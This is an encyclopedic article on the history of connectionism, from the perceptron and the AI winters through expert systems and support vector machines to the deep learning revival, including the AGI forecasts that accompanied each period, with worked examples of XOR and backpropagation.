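# The rise of deep learning after 2012 and the AGI predictions that followed

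## What connectionism, its rivals and AGI are

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that trains neural networks, which are made of many layers of simple computing units, on large numbers of examples. The idea was marginal for much of AI's history. Around 2012 neural networks began to beat the established methods of image recognition, and over the following years researchers in one field after another replaced their own methods with them. This success also revived predictions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine as capable as people across most cognitive tasks. Such predictions had been out of favour since the failures of the 1970s and 1980s.

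Connectionism is the older name for the approach, which builds intelligent behaviour from networks of simple units and learns the strengths of their connections from examples. Its historic opponent, symbolic AI, represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules and reasons by manipulating them. *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), a history of the dispute, distinguishes the two by where their rules come from. People write the rules for a symbolic machine, while training produces whatever rules a connectionist machine has.

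### Neurons, layers and the XOR problem

An artificial neuron, or unit, is a small piece of arithmetic. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products together with one further number, the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b, with output f(z)

In the original model, which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published in 1943, f is a threshold, so the unit switches on only if the sum is high enough. Modern networks mostly use functions with a more useful slope. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The rectified linear unit (ReLU) returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024), gives the example of a unit with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. For the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the sum is 0.87, which the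 sigmoid converts to 0.70.

A layer is a group of units that work side by side on the same inputs, and each layer's outputs become the next layer's inputs. Layers between the input and the output are hidden layers. The "deep" in deep learning refers to the number of layers. Papers today usually leave the input out of this count, though papers from the 1980s often include it. The function f must not be a straight line because, as Jurafsky and Martin show, two purely linear layers multiply out into a single linear layer with different weights.

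The function "exclusive or" (XOR), which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, is the easiest way to see what a hidden layer adds. A single threshold unit, which outputs 1 whenever w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above 0, cannot compute XOR with any weights. The input (0, 0) must give 0, so b cannot be positive. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) must give 1, so w₁ + b and w₂ + b are both above 0, and so is their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b. Since b is not positive, w₁ + w₂ + b is also above 0, so the unit outputs 1 for (1, 1), where XOR gives 0. Geometrically, the four inputs are the corners of a square and the unit divides them with one straight line, but no straight line puts two opposite corners on one side and the other two on the other. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons* made limits of this kind famous.

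Two layers are enough. Jurafsky and Martin use two hidden ReLU units, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and an output y = h₁ − 2h₂:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The hidden layer has moved both inputs that should produce a 1 to the same point, (1, 0), which a straight line can separate from the other two points. A hidden layer gives the data a new description in which the problem is easier. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, a 1986 book chapter by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, showed that one hidden unit is enough if the inputs also connect directly to the output. The hidden unit turns on only when both inputs are on, and its weight of −2 then keeps the output off.

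### How a network learns its weights

People picked the weights in the table above. Training finds them automatically, starting with a loss function, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are as a single number. A common choice is half the squared difference between the output and the correct answer, summed over the examples. Gradient descent then calculates how a slight increase in each weight would change the loss, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

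This calculation is difficult for a hidden unit because the training data don't specify what its output should be. Backpropagation solves the problem with the chain rule of calculus. A forward pass computes the outputs layer by layer. A backward pass then carries the error from the output back through the connections, multiplying by each weight and the slope of each unit's activation function, to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error.

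Changing the XOR network's output weight on h₂ from −2 to −1 introduces an error that training can reduce. For simplicity, the biases stay fixed. The input (1, 1) now gives h₁ = 2, h₂ = 1 and y = 1, where the target is 0, so the error is 1 and the loss is ½. Multiplying the error by each hidden unit's output gives gradients of 2 for the output weight on h₁ and 1 for the output weight on h₂. Multiplying the error by the output weights instead gives 1 for h₁ and −1 for h₂. Since both inputs are 1, these are also the gradients of the weights leading into each hidden unit. Training subtracts 0.05 times each gradient from the corresponding weight. The output weights become 0.9 and −1.05, the weights into h₁ fall to 0.95 and those into h₂ rise to 1.05. The output for (1, 1) drops from 1 to about 0.56, but the output for (1, 0), which was correct, also slips from 1 to about 0.80. Training therefore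 sums the gradients over many examples and repeats the step many times.

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) made backpropagation widely known in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, and noted that David Parker and Yann LeCun had found variants independently. Their main claim was that hidden units could learn to represent useful features of a task. In one experiment, they trained a network on 100 of the 104 facts in two family trees, one English and one Italian. Each fact identified a person's relative, such as Colin's aunt. The input had a separate unit for each person and did not encode nationality, generation or branch of the family. After training, one hidden unit mostly distinguished English from Italian people, another tracked generation, and a third tracked the branch of the family. The network also got the four remaining facts right.

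Gradient descent can settle in a local minimum, a point lower than its surroundings but not the lowest overall, and this weakness mattered a good deal in the following decades. It can't happen when the loss is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph, as with a bowl. The loss of a network of linear units with no hidden layer is convex, but with hidden units it generally isn't. Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledged the problem. They had no proof that it would be rare, but reported that in their experiments on very small problems, networks very rarely got stuck in poor local minima, and only when they had barely enough connections for the task.

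### Cats and dogs, by three methods

Telling cats from dogs in photographs is a fair comparison because a security test once relied on machines being bad at it. In *Asirra* (2007), Elson, Douceur and colleagues proposed keeping automated programs off websites by asking visitors to pick out the cats among twelve photographs of cats and dogs. People passed 99.6% of the time in under 30 seconds. The designers expected computers to have almost no chance without a major advance in machine vision.

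A symbolic program for this job would contain rules that a person wrote, such as "if the animal has slit pupils and retractable claws, conclude that it is a cat". Anyone can follow this reasoning, but the program can't easily tell whether the animal has those features. A photograph reaches it as a grid of brightness values, so somebody has to write further rules for finding slit pupils in that grid. Those rules have to cover eyes that are in shadow, half shut, seen from the side or hidden behind another cat, along with endless other exceptions.

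The second method learns from labelled examples, using measurements that researchers choose in advance, called hand-engineered features. It typically uses a support vector machine (SVM), which places the boundary between two classes so that the gap to the nearest examples on either side is as wide as possible. The SVM is the best-known kernel method. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two examples are, and it lets the SVM work as if each example had many extra features, without computing them individually. Extra features make it possible to handle XOR. With the product x₁x₂ as a third feature, x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ gives the correct output in all four cases. Training an SVM is also a convex problem, so it can't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

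In *Machine Learning Attacks Against the ASIRRA CAPTCHA*, Golle (2008) trained SVMs on colour and texture features and classified 82.7% of the pet photographs correctly, enough to pass the twelve-picture test about one time in ten. Four years later, Parkhi, Vedaldi and colleagues did far better in *Cats and Dogs* with a more elaborate design. They modelled the shape of the animal's face as one main part joined by notional springs to eight smaller parts, each matched against the directions of nearby edges. For the fur, they computed SIFT descriptors, a standard summary of small image patches, at regular points across the picture. They assigned each descriptor to one of 4,000 "visual words" and counted how often each word occurred in each region. An SVM combined the shape and fur features.

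The system was right about 95% of the time on their own collection of pet photographs. The face-shape model alone was right 92.9% of the time on the photographs from the security test, which gives it roughly a 42% chance of passing the test in one try. So the method already worked fairly well. Naming the right one of 37 breeds was harder, and the system did so about 57% of the time, or 59% when people had drawn the animals' outlines for it.

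A neural network takes in raw pixels and outputs a probability of "cat". Training adjusts all the layers in between, and nobody specifies edges, faces or visual words. SVMs and neural networks both transform the input until a simple boundary can separate the classes. *Feedforward Deep Networks*, a chapter from a 2015 textbook draft, explains that kernel machines such as SVMs fix that transformation in advance, while hidden layers learn it. Learning features takes many examples, so Jurafsky and Martin recommend deep networks for tasks that have enough of them. Parkhi and colleagues had 3,680 training photographs, and with so few, a designer's knowledge of what to measure is very useful.

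### Which rival lost in 2012

The methods that neural networks displaced in image recognition were mostly statistical learning on hand-engineered features, as in the work of Parkhi and colleagues. Popular accounts often say instead that neural networks defeated symbolic AI in 2012. A computer vision researcher whom Cardon and colleagues interviewed in 2018 recalled that the losing side in the decisive 2012 contest "weren't exactly formal logic people", but believed that one should understand the features and be able to explain why each was there. This is one anonymous and rather colourful memory, but the published methods of the period support it.

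Symbolic AI had lost its lead well before 2012. Cardon and colleagues compared citations to two large sets of publications, one found with search terms such as "expert system" and "logic programming", the other with terms such as "perceptron" and "artificial neural network". The symbolic publications took the lead in the early 1960s, and the connectionist ones regained it in the mid-1990s. This does not show that neural networks then led machine learning, since neither list of search terms included support vector machines (SVMs). In the study's map of which researchers are cited together, Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of the SVM, falls on the connectionist side with Geoffrey Hinton and LeCun. By that measure, both sides in the contest of 2012 already agreed that machines should learn from data.

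The decline of symbolic AI followed what historians call the second AI winter. An AI winter is a period when funding and interest shrink after expectations have run too high. The dates of a winter depend on the field. *The XOR Problem*, a chapter of an online course, dates the first winter from about 1969 to 1986, but those dates are for neural network research, and symbolic AI's winters came at different times.

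### AGI, HLMI and the weight of a definition

AGI has no single accepted definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, uses the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. Surveys of researchers usually ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) instead. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) set the common wording, under which HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is a stricter standard than the RAND report's, because it requires every task rather than most work. Some older surveys define HLMI differently.

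A 2023 survey of AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024), shows how much the wording of a question can change the forecast date. The respondents' combined forecast gave an even chance of HLMI by 2047. For "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, it gave an even chance by 2116.

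The gap is odd, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and a machine that beats people at every task ought to beat them at every occupation. Sarma and colleagues explain the later date by saying that full automation also requires economic deployment, but respondents were told to "think feasibility, not adoption", which rules out that explanation. The preceding questions may have mattered more. Respondents first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to name an occupation they expected to be among the last automated, which would draw their attention to the hard cases. Whatever its cause, the gap wasn't new in 2023. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* had already reported much later forecasts for full automation than for HLMI.

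## Earlier cycles of confidence and disappointment, 1956–1993

The first forecasts of human-level machines also lacked an agreed definition. They came in the years after the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, for which John McCarthy had coined the term "artificial intelligence". Researchers had a few striking results on small problems, and some of the most prominent expected general intelligence within a decade or two. It did not arrive, and some of the funding went elsewhere. A second boom in the 1980s, built on programs called expert systems, also ended in disappointment. Neural networks had a smaller revival during the same period.

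### The perceptron and its press coverage

The most famous early neural network was the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory. A grid of light sensors fed a layer of "association units" through fixed connections, most of them random. The association units fed the output units through a single layer of connections, the only ones that training changed. The first machine, the Mark I, had 400 sensors, 512 association units and 8 outputs.

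In July 1958, before the perceptron had been built, Rosenblatt demonstrated a simulation of it to the press in Washington. The program saw squares on the left or right of its field of view and named the correct side in 97 of 100 trials. The result was weaker than it sounds because the perceptron judged two images to be similar if they overlapped on the grid, as Olazaran (1991) explains in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*. He thinks it would have failed to tell squares from triangles if each shape had appeared on both sides. Rosenblatt's theory was more optimistic. In his laboratory's magazine, he calculated that a small perceptron trained on 100 squares and 100 circles would classify a new square or circle correctly 85% of the time (Rosenblatt, 1958).

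The *New York Times* reported on 8 July that the Navy, which was paying for the work, expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Later writers often attribute this forecast to Rosenblatt instead. A second *Times* article, which Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* dates to 13 July, credited him by name with the milder claims that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names, and that translating speech would take one more, difficult step. Neural networks did both about half a century later.

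In his own article, Rosenblatt announced a machine "capable of perceiving, recognizing, and identifying its surroundings without any human training or control", but warned that "we cannot expect practical applications in the immediate future" and that the next stage might take two years or ten. His list of eventual uses included translation, library research, automatic pilots and a robot passenger for space flights, but not consciousness or reproduction. In 1962 he complained that the press had shown the discretion of "a pack of happy bloodhounds". But some of the excitement came from Rosenblatt himself, who, as Olazaran notes, wrote in 1959 that the perceptron was the first machine "capable of having original ideas".

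### What Simon and Minsky predicted

Researchers in symbolic AI made broader forecasts, and put dates on some of them. Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down many of the original texts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, and read them in context. The best known are these:

| Forecaster and source | Claim | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, talk in 1957, published with Allen Newell in 1958 | A computer will "be the world's chess champion" | 1967 | IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 |
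| Simon, 1960 | Machines will be capable "of doing any work that a man can do" | 1980 | Not met |
| I. J. Good, mathematician, 1962 | Machines will design better machines, causing an explosive development in science | 1978 | Not met; by 1970 Good expected such a machine in about 1994, give or take ten years |
| Marvin Minsky, *Computation*, 1967 | The problem of creating AI "will be substantially solved" | "Within a generation" | Not met by the late 1990s |
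| Minsky, as quoted in *Life* magazine, 1970 | "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" | 1973 to 1978 | Not met; Minsky denied the quotation |

In the 1957 talk, Simon also predicted that machines would handle the whole range of problems to which people had applied their minds. He gave no date more specific than the "visible future".

Writers often date Simon's line about "any work" to 1965, when it appeared in his book *The Shape of Automation*, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960. He also doubts that Simon meant human-level machines, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. This is a weak reason for doubt, since people can have a comparative advantage in some work even when machines are better at everything, if the machines' time is worth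 more elsewhere. The historian Thomas Haigh's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes another version of the forecast from 1960, in which Simon wrote that in "much less than 25 years" there would be "the technical capability of substituting machines for any and all human functions in organizations". Simon seems to have meant this literally, but he was forecasting what machines could do, whereas the modern definition of HLMI also requires them to be cheaper than people.

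The *Life* quotation is much less reliable. The journalist Brad Darrach attributed it to Minsky in an article about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bertram Raphael, who worked at SRI, said that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also misspelt the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that Shakey could travel about the moon for months, although the robot could barely get down a straight corridor.

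Minsky's recollection is not conclusive either. He later said that he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent machine might take "four to four hundred years", but Muehlhauser found no record of him endorsing that view before 1981. It is probably impossible now to establish what Minsky told Darrach. The 1967 sentence is better evidence of his views because he published it himself, and in it he allowed a generation rather than eight years.

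Other researchers were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, while 42% thought they would take more than 50.

### Military money

The military provided most of the money for AI research in the United States. The Office of Naval Research supported Rosenblatt from July 1957. In the 1960s the main sponsor was the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), which reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. ARPA gave most of this money to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Stanford, without competitive review or promised results.

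This arrangement rewarded optimism. Haigh argues in Communications of the ACM that because AI had no commercial products, researchers had to persuade a few rich sponsors that spectacular success was near. The sponsors needed publicity too. Marshall Yovits, who oversaw the perceptron grant for the Navy, told Olazaran that a government agency has to issue press releases to keep public support. More cautious researchers had less reason to publish a date for their predictions, though none of this shows that Simon or Rosenblatt was insincere.

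Machine translation was the first field to lose its American funding. In 1966 a government advisory committee reported that no machine had yet translated general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of one doing so.

### Dreyfus and the first step

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus questioned whether the early results supported the forecasts. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, he reviewed work on games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. In each area he found quick success on simple cases, followed by a slowdown. He expected this pattern to continue because the programs worked through explicit alternatives, while people mostly notice what matters without listing everything else.

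A search program's early success on short problems is very little evidence that it can solve longer ones, unless somebody finds a way to avoid most of the search. Suppose a program has 10 possible actions at every step and tries every sequence. It has to check 100 sequences to find a two-step plan and 10 billion to find a ten-step plan. If it solves the two-step problem in a second, it would need more than three years for the ten-step problem.

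This mistake is now called the first-step fallacy. *Fortune* magazine used the phrase in 1982 for the assumption that success with a simple system is the first step towards a practical, intelligent machine. Dreyfus, who is often credited with the phrase, attributed it to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Pointing out this fallacy is a good argument against confident forecasts of early success, but it doesn't show that the goal is far away, because no one can tell from a first step how many steps remain.

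Muehlhauser read Dreyfus's 1965 report expecting to find it weak, but concluded that its criticisms were largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. He admits that he had the benefit of hindsight, and notes that Dreyfus wrote loosely, often saying that a "digital computer" could not do something when he meant a computer running the symbolic programs of the time. AI researchers hardly responded, and often misrepresented Dreyfus when they did.

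Dreyfus had found one ally among the field's founders. In 1961 Claude Shannon, who created information theory and had attended the Dartmouth workshop, suggested that pattern recognition and translation might need a different kind of computer. In such a machine, groups of components would perform a function together and no single component would have an easily described job, much as in a neural network. Yet in 1963 Shannon expected no spectacular results from simulated networks for a decade or two, unless there was a breakthrough in understanding the brain.

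### What *Perceptrons* proved

Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert attacked the perceptron directly in *Perceptrons* (1969), which examined what a single trained layer could compute if each association unit received input from only a small part of the grid. The restriction mattered because the machine's appeal was that it combined many simple, local measurements.

One of their proofs concerns whether a figure is connected, meaning all in one piece. They drew four long figures that differed only at their two ends, which were too far apart for any association unit to see both. The original figure is in two pieces. Changing the left end joins the pieces, and so does changing the right end, but changing both leaves two pieces again. Let S be the total weighted signal for the original figure, measured relative to the output unit's threshold. Let L and R be the amounts that the changes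 at the left and right ends add to it. A perceptron that answers "connected" when the total is above 0 must satisfy four conditions:

S ≤ 0  
S + L > 0  
S + R > 0  
S + L + R ≤ 0

The first three conditions make L and R positive, so S + L + R is greater than S + L. Since S + L is above 0, the fourth condition is impossible. This is the XOR argument again, with the two ends of the figure in place of the two inputs.

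Minsky and Papert proved a similar result for parity, the question of whether the number of active sensors is odd or even. At least one association unit has to take input from the entire grid. For connectedness, too, no fixed number of inputs per unit is enough for grids of every size, even when the units can take input from scattered points. On a grid of 100 by 100, some units would need input from many hundreds of points each. The book pointed out that an ordinary computer program can solve both problems easily.

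The theorems did not cover networks with several trained layers. Researchers had known since at least the early 1960s that a hidden layer could get around some of these limits, but they had no good way to train one. Minsky and Papert offered only what they called an intuitive judgement that extending the perceptron to more layers would be "sterile". Rumelhart and colleagues' 1986 work on backpropagation contradicted that judgement but not the theorems.

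Olazaran found that two leading neural network groups, Bernard Widrow's at Stanford and Charles Rosen's at SRI, had moved to other work by the mid-1960s, after failing to find an adequate method for training several layers. This doesn't fit well with the popular story that Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969) killed neural network research, which Papert (1988) mocked as a romantic story with echoes of a fairy tale. The book did arise partly from a contest over funding. Minsky told Olazaran that neural network researchers "were trying to get money to build bigger machines", and Papert admitted to "some hostility in the energy behind the research". Rosenblatt kept working on neural networks, increasingly isolated, and died in a boating accident in 1971.

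### The Lighthill report and the disputed first winter

Britain's Science Research Council asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to review the field. According to Haigh, the council wanted grounds for withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the country's most important centre for AI. In his 1973 report, Lighthill supported practical automation and the use of computers to study the brain, but opposed the ambitious work that was supposed to unite them in a general science of machine intelligence. He wrote that no part of the field had produced "the major impact that was then promised".

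Lighthill criticized the habit of treating narrow achievements as progress towards general intelligence, an argument close to Dreyfus's. The council's motive is a reason to read the report with care, but it doesn't show that his argument is wrong. The British government then ended its support for AI at all but two universities, according to a standard textbook that Muehlhauser quotes. In the United States, Congress had barred ARPA from funding research without a direct military purpose, a rule that affected far more than AI. Congress was concerned about the military's influence on universities during the Vietnam War.

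Haigh disputes that these cuts amounted to a first AI winter. Membership of the main American special interest group for AI was 1,241 when Lighthill's report appeared, and it had almost tripled to 3,500 by mid-1978. But membership measures interest rather than funding, and Haigh accepts that the best-known laboratories may have suffered. Confidence in the forecasts did collapse, and by the mid-1970s most researchers had learned not to predict that human-level machines would arrive soon.

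### Expert systems and the boom of the 1980s

The next boom began with expert systems, which had the more modest goal of imitating a specialist in one narrow field, using rules that people wrote. MYCIN, a Stanford program for diagnosing blood infections, had rules like this one: if the organism is rod-shaped, gram-negative and anaerobic, there is suggestive evidence that it is *Bacteroides*. A separate program, the inference engine, chained the rules together to reach a conclusion. "Knowledge engineers" interviewed experts, turned their answers into rules, ran test cases, and went back to the experts whenever the system made a mistake.

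The commercial showpiece was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University designed for the computer manufacturer DEC. It turned customers' orders into complete, workable configurations, and began with 480 rules. DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, a figure Haigh repeats in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM). By 1988 DEC had 40 expert systems, and the chemical company DuPont had 100 in use and 500 more in development.

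Most predictions in this period were about useful specialist programs. Edward Feigenbaum, who led the work on expert systems at Stanford, claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match the decisions of a capable professional. Muehlhauser's sources contain only three published forecasts of human-level machines between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. All three extrapolated computer power until it matched an estimate of the brain's. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec put the brain at about 10 trillion calculations per second and expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010. More expensive supercomputers passed it soon after 2000 but did not become as capable as people.

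Governments paid for much of the boom. In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers that people could use in ordinary language. Feigenbaum presented it as a threat to American industry and called for "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future". Britain restored the funding it had cut after Lighthill's report. DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and spent roughly $1 billion on it over ten years. Its planners assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use once computers became faster. They chose a self-driving military vehicle as a test.

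At a conference panel in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which, within five years, Strategic Computing collapsed, the Fifth Generation made no progress, every start-up failed and funding disappeared. He said some people called this scenario the "AI winter". McDermott considered it unlikely, but it proved largely accurate.

### Why the rule bases failed

DARPA abandoned its autonomous vehicle project at the end of 1987, although some related research at Carnegie Mellon proved useful later. Japan's project ended in 1992 without producing the intelligent computers it had promised. The market for expert system software collapsed around the same time, and cheaper general-purpose computers overtook the special workstations that start-ups had built to run AI programs.

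Expert systems were brittle, meaning they failed abruptly on cases their builders had not foreseen. A medical rule base contains only its rules, so it can't detect that a patient's recorded age is impossible unless somebody has written a rule for that. Adding rules helps with foreseen cases, but each new rule can interact with the old ones in unexpected ways.

Maintenance was the other problem. DEC's products kept changing, so XCON's rules had to change as well. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported in 1987 that the system had grown to about 6,200 rules, roughly half of which changed every year. By 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems. Companies that had bought the software to save on experts now had to hire specialists to maintain it. Scarcity was raising these specialists' wages, and most companies, unlike DEC, couldn't justify the expense.

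The most ambitious remedy for brittleness was to write down common sense. Doug Lenat's Cyc project, which began in the mid-1980s, aimed to encode enough everyday knowledge for the system to learn the rest by reading. Lenat estimated that the first part would take 2,000 person-years. Cyc now has about 30 million rules but has not reached that goal, partly because, according to Haigh, it proved impossible to build a single consistent knowledge base.

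### The second rise of neural networks

Neural networks were almost absent from AI teaching when the expert systems boom began. Elaine Rich dismissed them in two sentences of her 1983 textbook, writing that no attempt to build a learning program from a random network had succeeded. Three years later, Rumelhart and colleagues published their backpropagation papers.

NETtalk was the most persuasive demonstration of the method. Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained it to pronounce English text, which is difficult because the same letter can stand for several sounds. The network saw seven letters at a time and chose the sound of the middle one, using the others as context. It had 203 input units, 80 hidden units and 26 output units. After training on a transcript of about 1,000 words of a child's speech, it chose the right sound for 95% of the letters. On a new passage from the same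 child, it was right 78% of the time.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg played NETtalk's output through a speech synthesiser, so listeners could hear it progress from babble to recognisable words during training. DECtalk, the established alternative, used hand-written pronunciation rules and was more accurate. NETtalk was given no rules and learned from examples in a matter of hours.

Researchers founded the International Neural Network Society in 1987 and held a large conference in San Diego the same year. DARPA studied neural networks in 1987 and 1988 and then started a funding programme, though one much smaller than Strategic Computing.

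The claims that accompanied this revival were mainly about the human mind and rarely included dates for human-level machines. In 1986 Rumelhart and James McClelland described a network that learned the past tenses of English verbs. It first learned *went* correctly, then made errors such as *goed*, and later recovered, as children do. They concluded that one could explain this development "without recourse to the notion of a 'rule'", which directly challenged symbolic accounts of language.

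Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 with a long critique in the journal *Cognition*. Rumelhart and McClelland had trained their network on 10 common verbs, 8 of them irregular, and had then added 410 more at once, most of them regular. Pinker and Prince argued that this jump caused the childlike errors, and that children's vocabularies show no such jump. The network's only input was the sound of a verb, so it could not give *ring* and *wring* different past tenses, although English speakers say *rang* and *wrung*. Some of its mistakes were very unlike a child's, such as *membled* for *mailed*. Pinker and Prince also argued that such a network could learn patterns found in no human language just as easily as patterns that languages do use.

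The first objections to the past-tense network were strong, but they applied to its particular design, which had no hidden layer and encoded sounds poorly. In 1991 Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman trained a network with a hidden layer on a vocabulary of constant size, and it still made some errors like those of children. The more general objection was harder to answer, because a method that can learn almost any pattern doesn't explain why people learn only some of them. This flexibility was an advantage for engineers if they had enough examples and computing power. In the 1990s they usually had too little of both, and many turned to support vector machines and other statistical methods.

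## Neural networks as a minority approach, 1993–2011

The support vector machine (SVM) arrived in the early 1990s, as the second wave of enthusiasm for neural networks was fading. By 2000 SVMs were more fashionable than neural networks, and only a few groups still worked on networks with many layers. These groups argued for years that other researchers cared too much about mathematical guarantees, but they needed far more data and computing power to convince them.

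### Why support vector machines won

An SVM with a kernel classifies a new example x by comparing it with the training examples x₁ to xₙ:

f(x) = b + α₁K(x, x₁) + α₂K(x, x₂) + … + αₙK(x, xₙ)

The sign of f(x) gives the class. Researchers choose the kernel K in advance, so training only finds b and the α's, which is a convex problem with a single minimum loss. Vladimir Vapnik and others had also developed a theory that bounds how much worse a classifier can do on new examples than on its training examples. The theory was attractive when data were scarce, and SVMs worked very well on small datasets.

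Two people could train the same neural network from different random starting weights and get different results. Bengio and LeCun wrote in *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI* (2007) that most research had kept to a single hidden layer because networks with more than two or three layers were so hard to train. A computer vision researcher told Cardon and colleagues that only five laboratories in the world knew how to make deep networks work. Researchers outside those laboratories had a good practical reason to prefer a method that gave everyone the same answer.

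The best counterexample was Yann LeCun's convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns at every position in an image. LeCun developed it at Bell Labs to read handwritten digits, and banks were using it by the mid-1990s. According to a book by the journalist Cade Metz, quoted in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, the network at one point read more than 10% of all cheques deposited in the United States. But attempts to apply neural networks to larger and more complex images went badly.

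### The dispute over convexity

In a talk in December 2007, LeCun (2007), in *Who is afraid of non-convex loss functions?*, told machine learning researchers that they were suffering from an epidemic of "convexivitis". They treated convexity as a virtue in any new model, he argued, although it often forced them to use an unsuitable one. He compared the error rates of SVMs and convolutional networks on several image datasets, including MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images:

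| Task | SVM | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1.4% | 0.6% to 0.8% |
| Objects on plain backgrounds | 11.6% | 5.8% |
| Objects shifted about, on cluttered backgrounds | 43.3% | 7.8% |

The network in the last row used images from two cameras. With one camera, its error was 20.8%, still less than half the SVM's. LeCun then replaced the network's last layer with an SVM trained on the features the remaining layers had learned, and the error fell to 5.9%. Evidently the SVM worked well as a final step, and its trouble with the cluttered images came from the image representation it was given.

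The comparison was a little unfair, because these SVMs received raw pixels, while computer vision researchers normally gave SVMs hand-engineered features. The MNIST results were also closer than the table suggests, because researchers could improve either method by adding slightly distorted copies of the training digits. *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, 2003) lists an SVM trained this way with an error of 0.6%, the same as the paper's own convolutional network with simple distortions. More elaborate, elastic distortions reduced the network's error to 0.4%, the best result known at the time, but a lead of only about 20 test images.

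LeCun still had to explain why training would not get stuck. The XOR network described earlier shows the difficulty. Swapping its two hidden units, along with their weights, gives a second network with exactly the same outputs, so both have a loss of 0. Halfway between the two sets of weights, each hidden unit has a bias of −0.5 and an output weight of −0.5. That network outputs −0.5 for (0, 1) and (1, 0), where the correct answer is 1, and −1.5 for (1, 1), where it is 0. Its total loss is 3.375. The loss is therefore not convex, because a convex loss could not rise between two points where it is 0.

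The problem may be harmless, because the two solutions in this example are equally good and it doesn't matter which one training finds. A layer of 10 hidden units can be arranged in about 3.6 million equivalent orders. LeCun argued that many local minima of a large network are equivalent, and that gradient descent is unreliable mainly when a network is barely big enough for its task, much as Rumelhart and colleagues had noticed in 1986. He advised making the network much larger than necessary and discouraging needlessly complicated solutions during training. He had no proof that this would work, but in his experience large networks gave very consistent results.

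He told those who wanted a proof that "when empirical evidence and theory disagree, the theory is wrong." This is too strong, since the theorems about SVMs were correct. They guaranteed the best α's for a given kernel, but if the kernel is unsuitable, even the best α's can still leave an error of 43%. His results did support his more modest point, that researchers shouldn't reject a method that works just because nobody has proved that it should. He also wanted researchers to keep looking for the missing guarantees.

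A year later, LeCun (2008) added an argument from human learning in *EndtoEnd Learning*. If intelligence were a convex problem, he wrote, "the order in which we learn things would not matter", because every starting point would lead to the same solution. People do usually need arithmetic before algebra, but the argument is about general intelligence, and it gave a researcher who wanted to classify photographs little reason to give up SVMs.

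### Depth instead of width

Bengio and LeCun's more precise objection to kernel machines was that they are shallow. An SVM has one wide layer of comparisons with stored examples, followed by a weighted sum. Theorems showed that such a machine could approximate any function, but not how large it would have to be.

Their simplest example was parity, the odd-or-even problem that Minsky and Papert had used against the perceptron. For 32 inputs, a five-level tree of 31 XOR gates is enough, while a flat formula that lists every odd combination needs more than 2 billion terms. Each extra input doubles the number of terms but adds only one gate to the tree.

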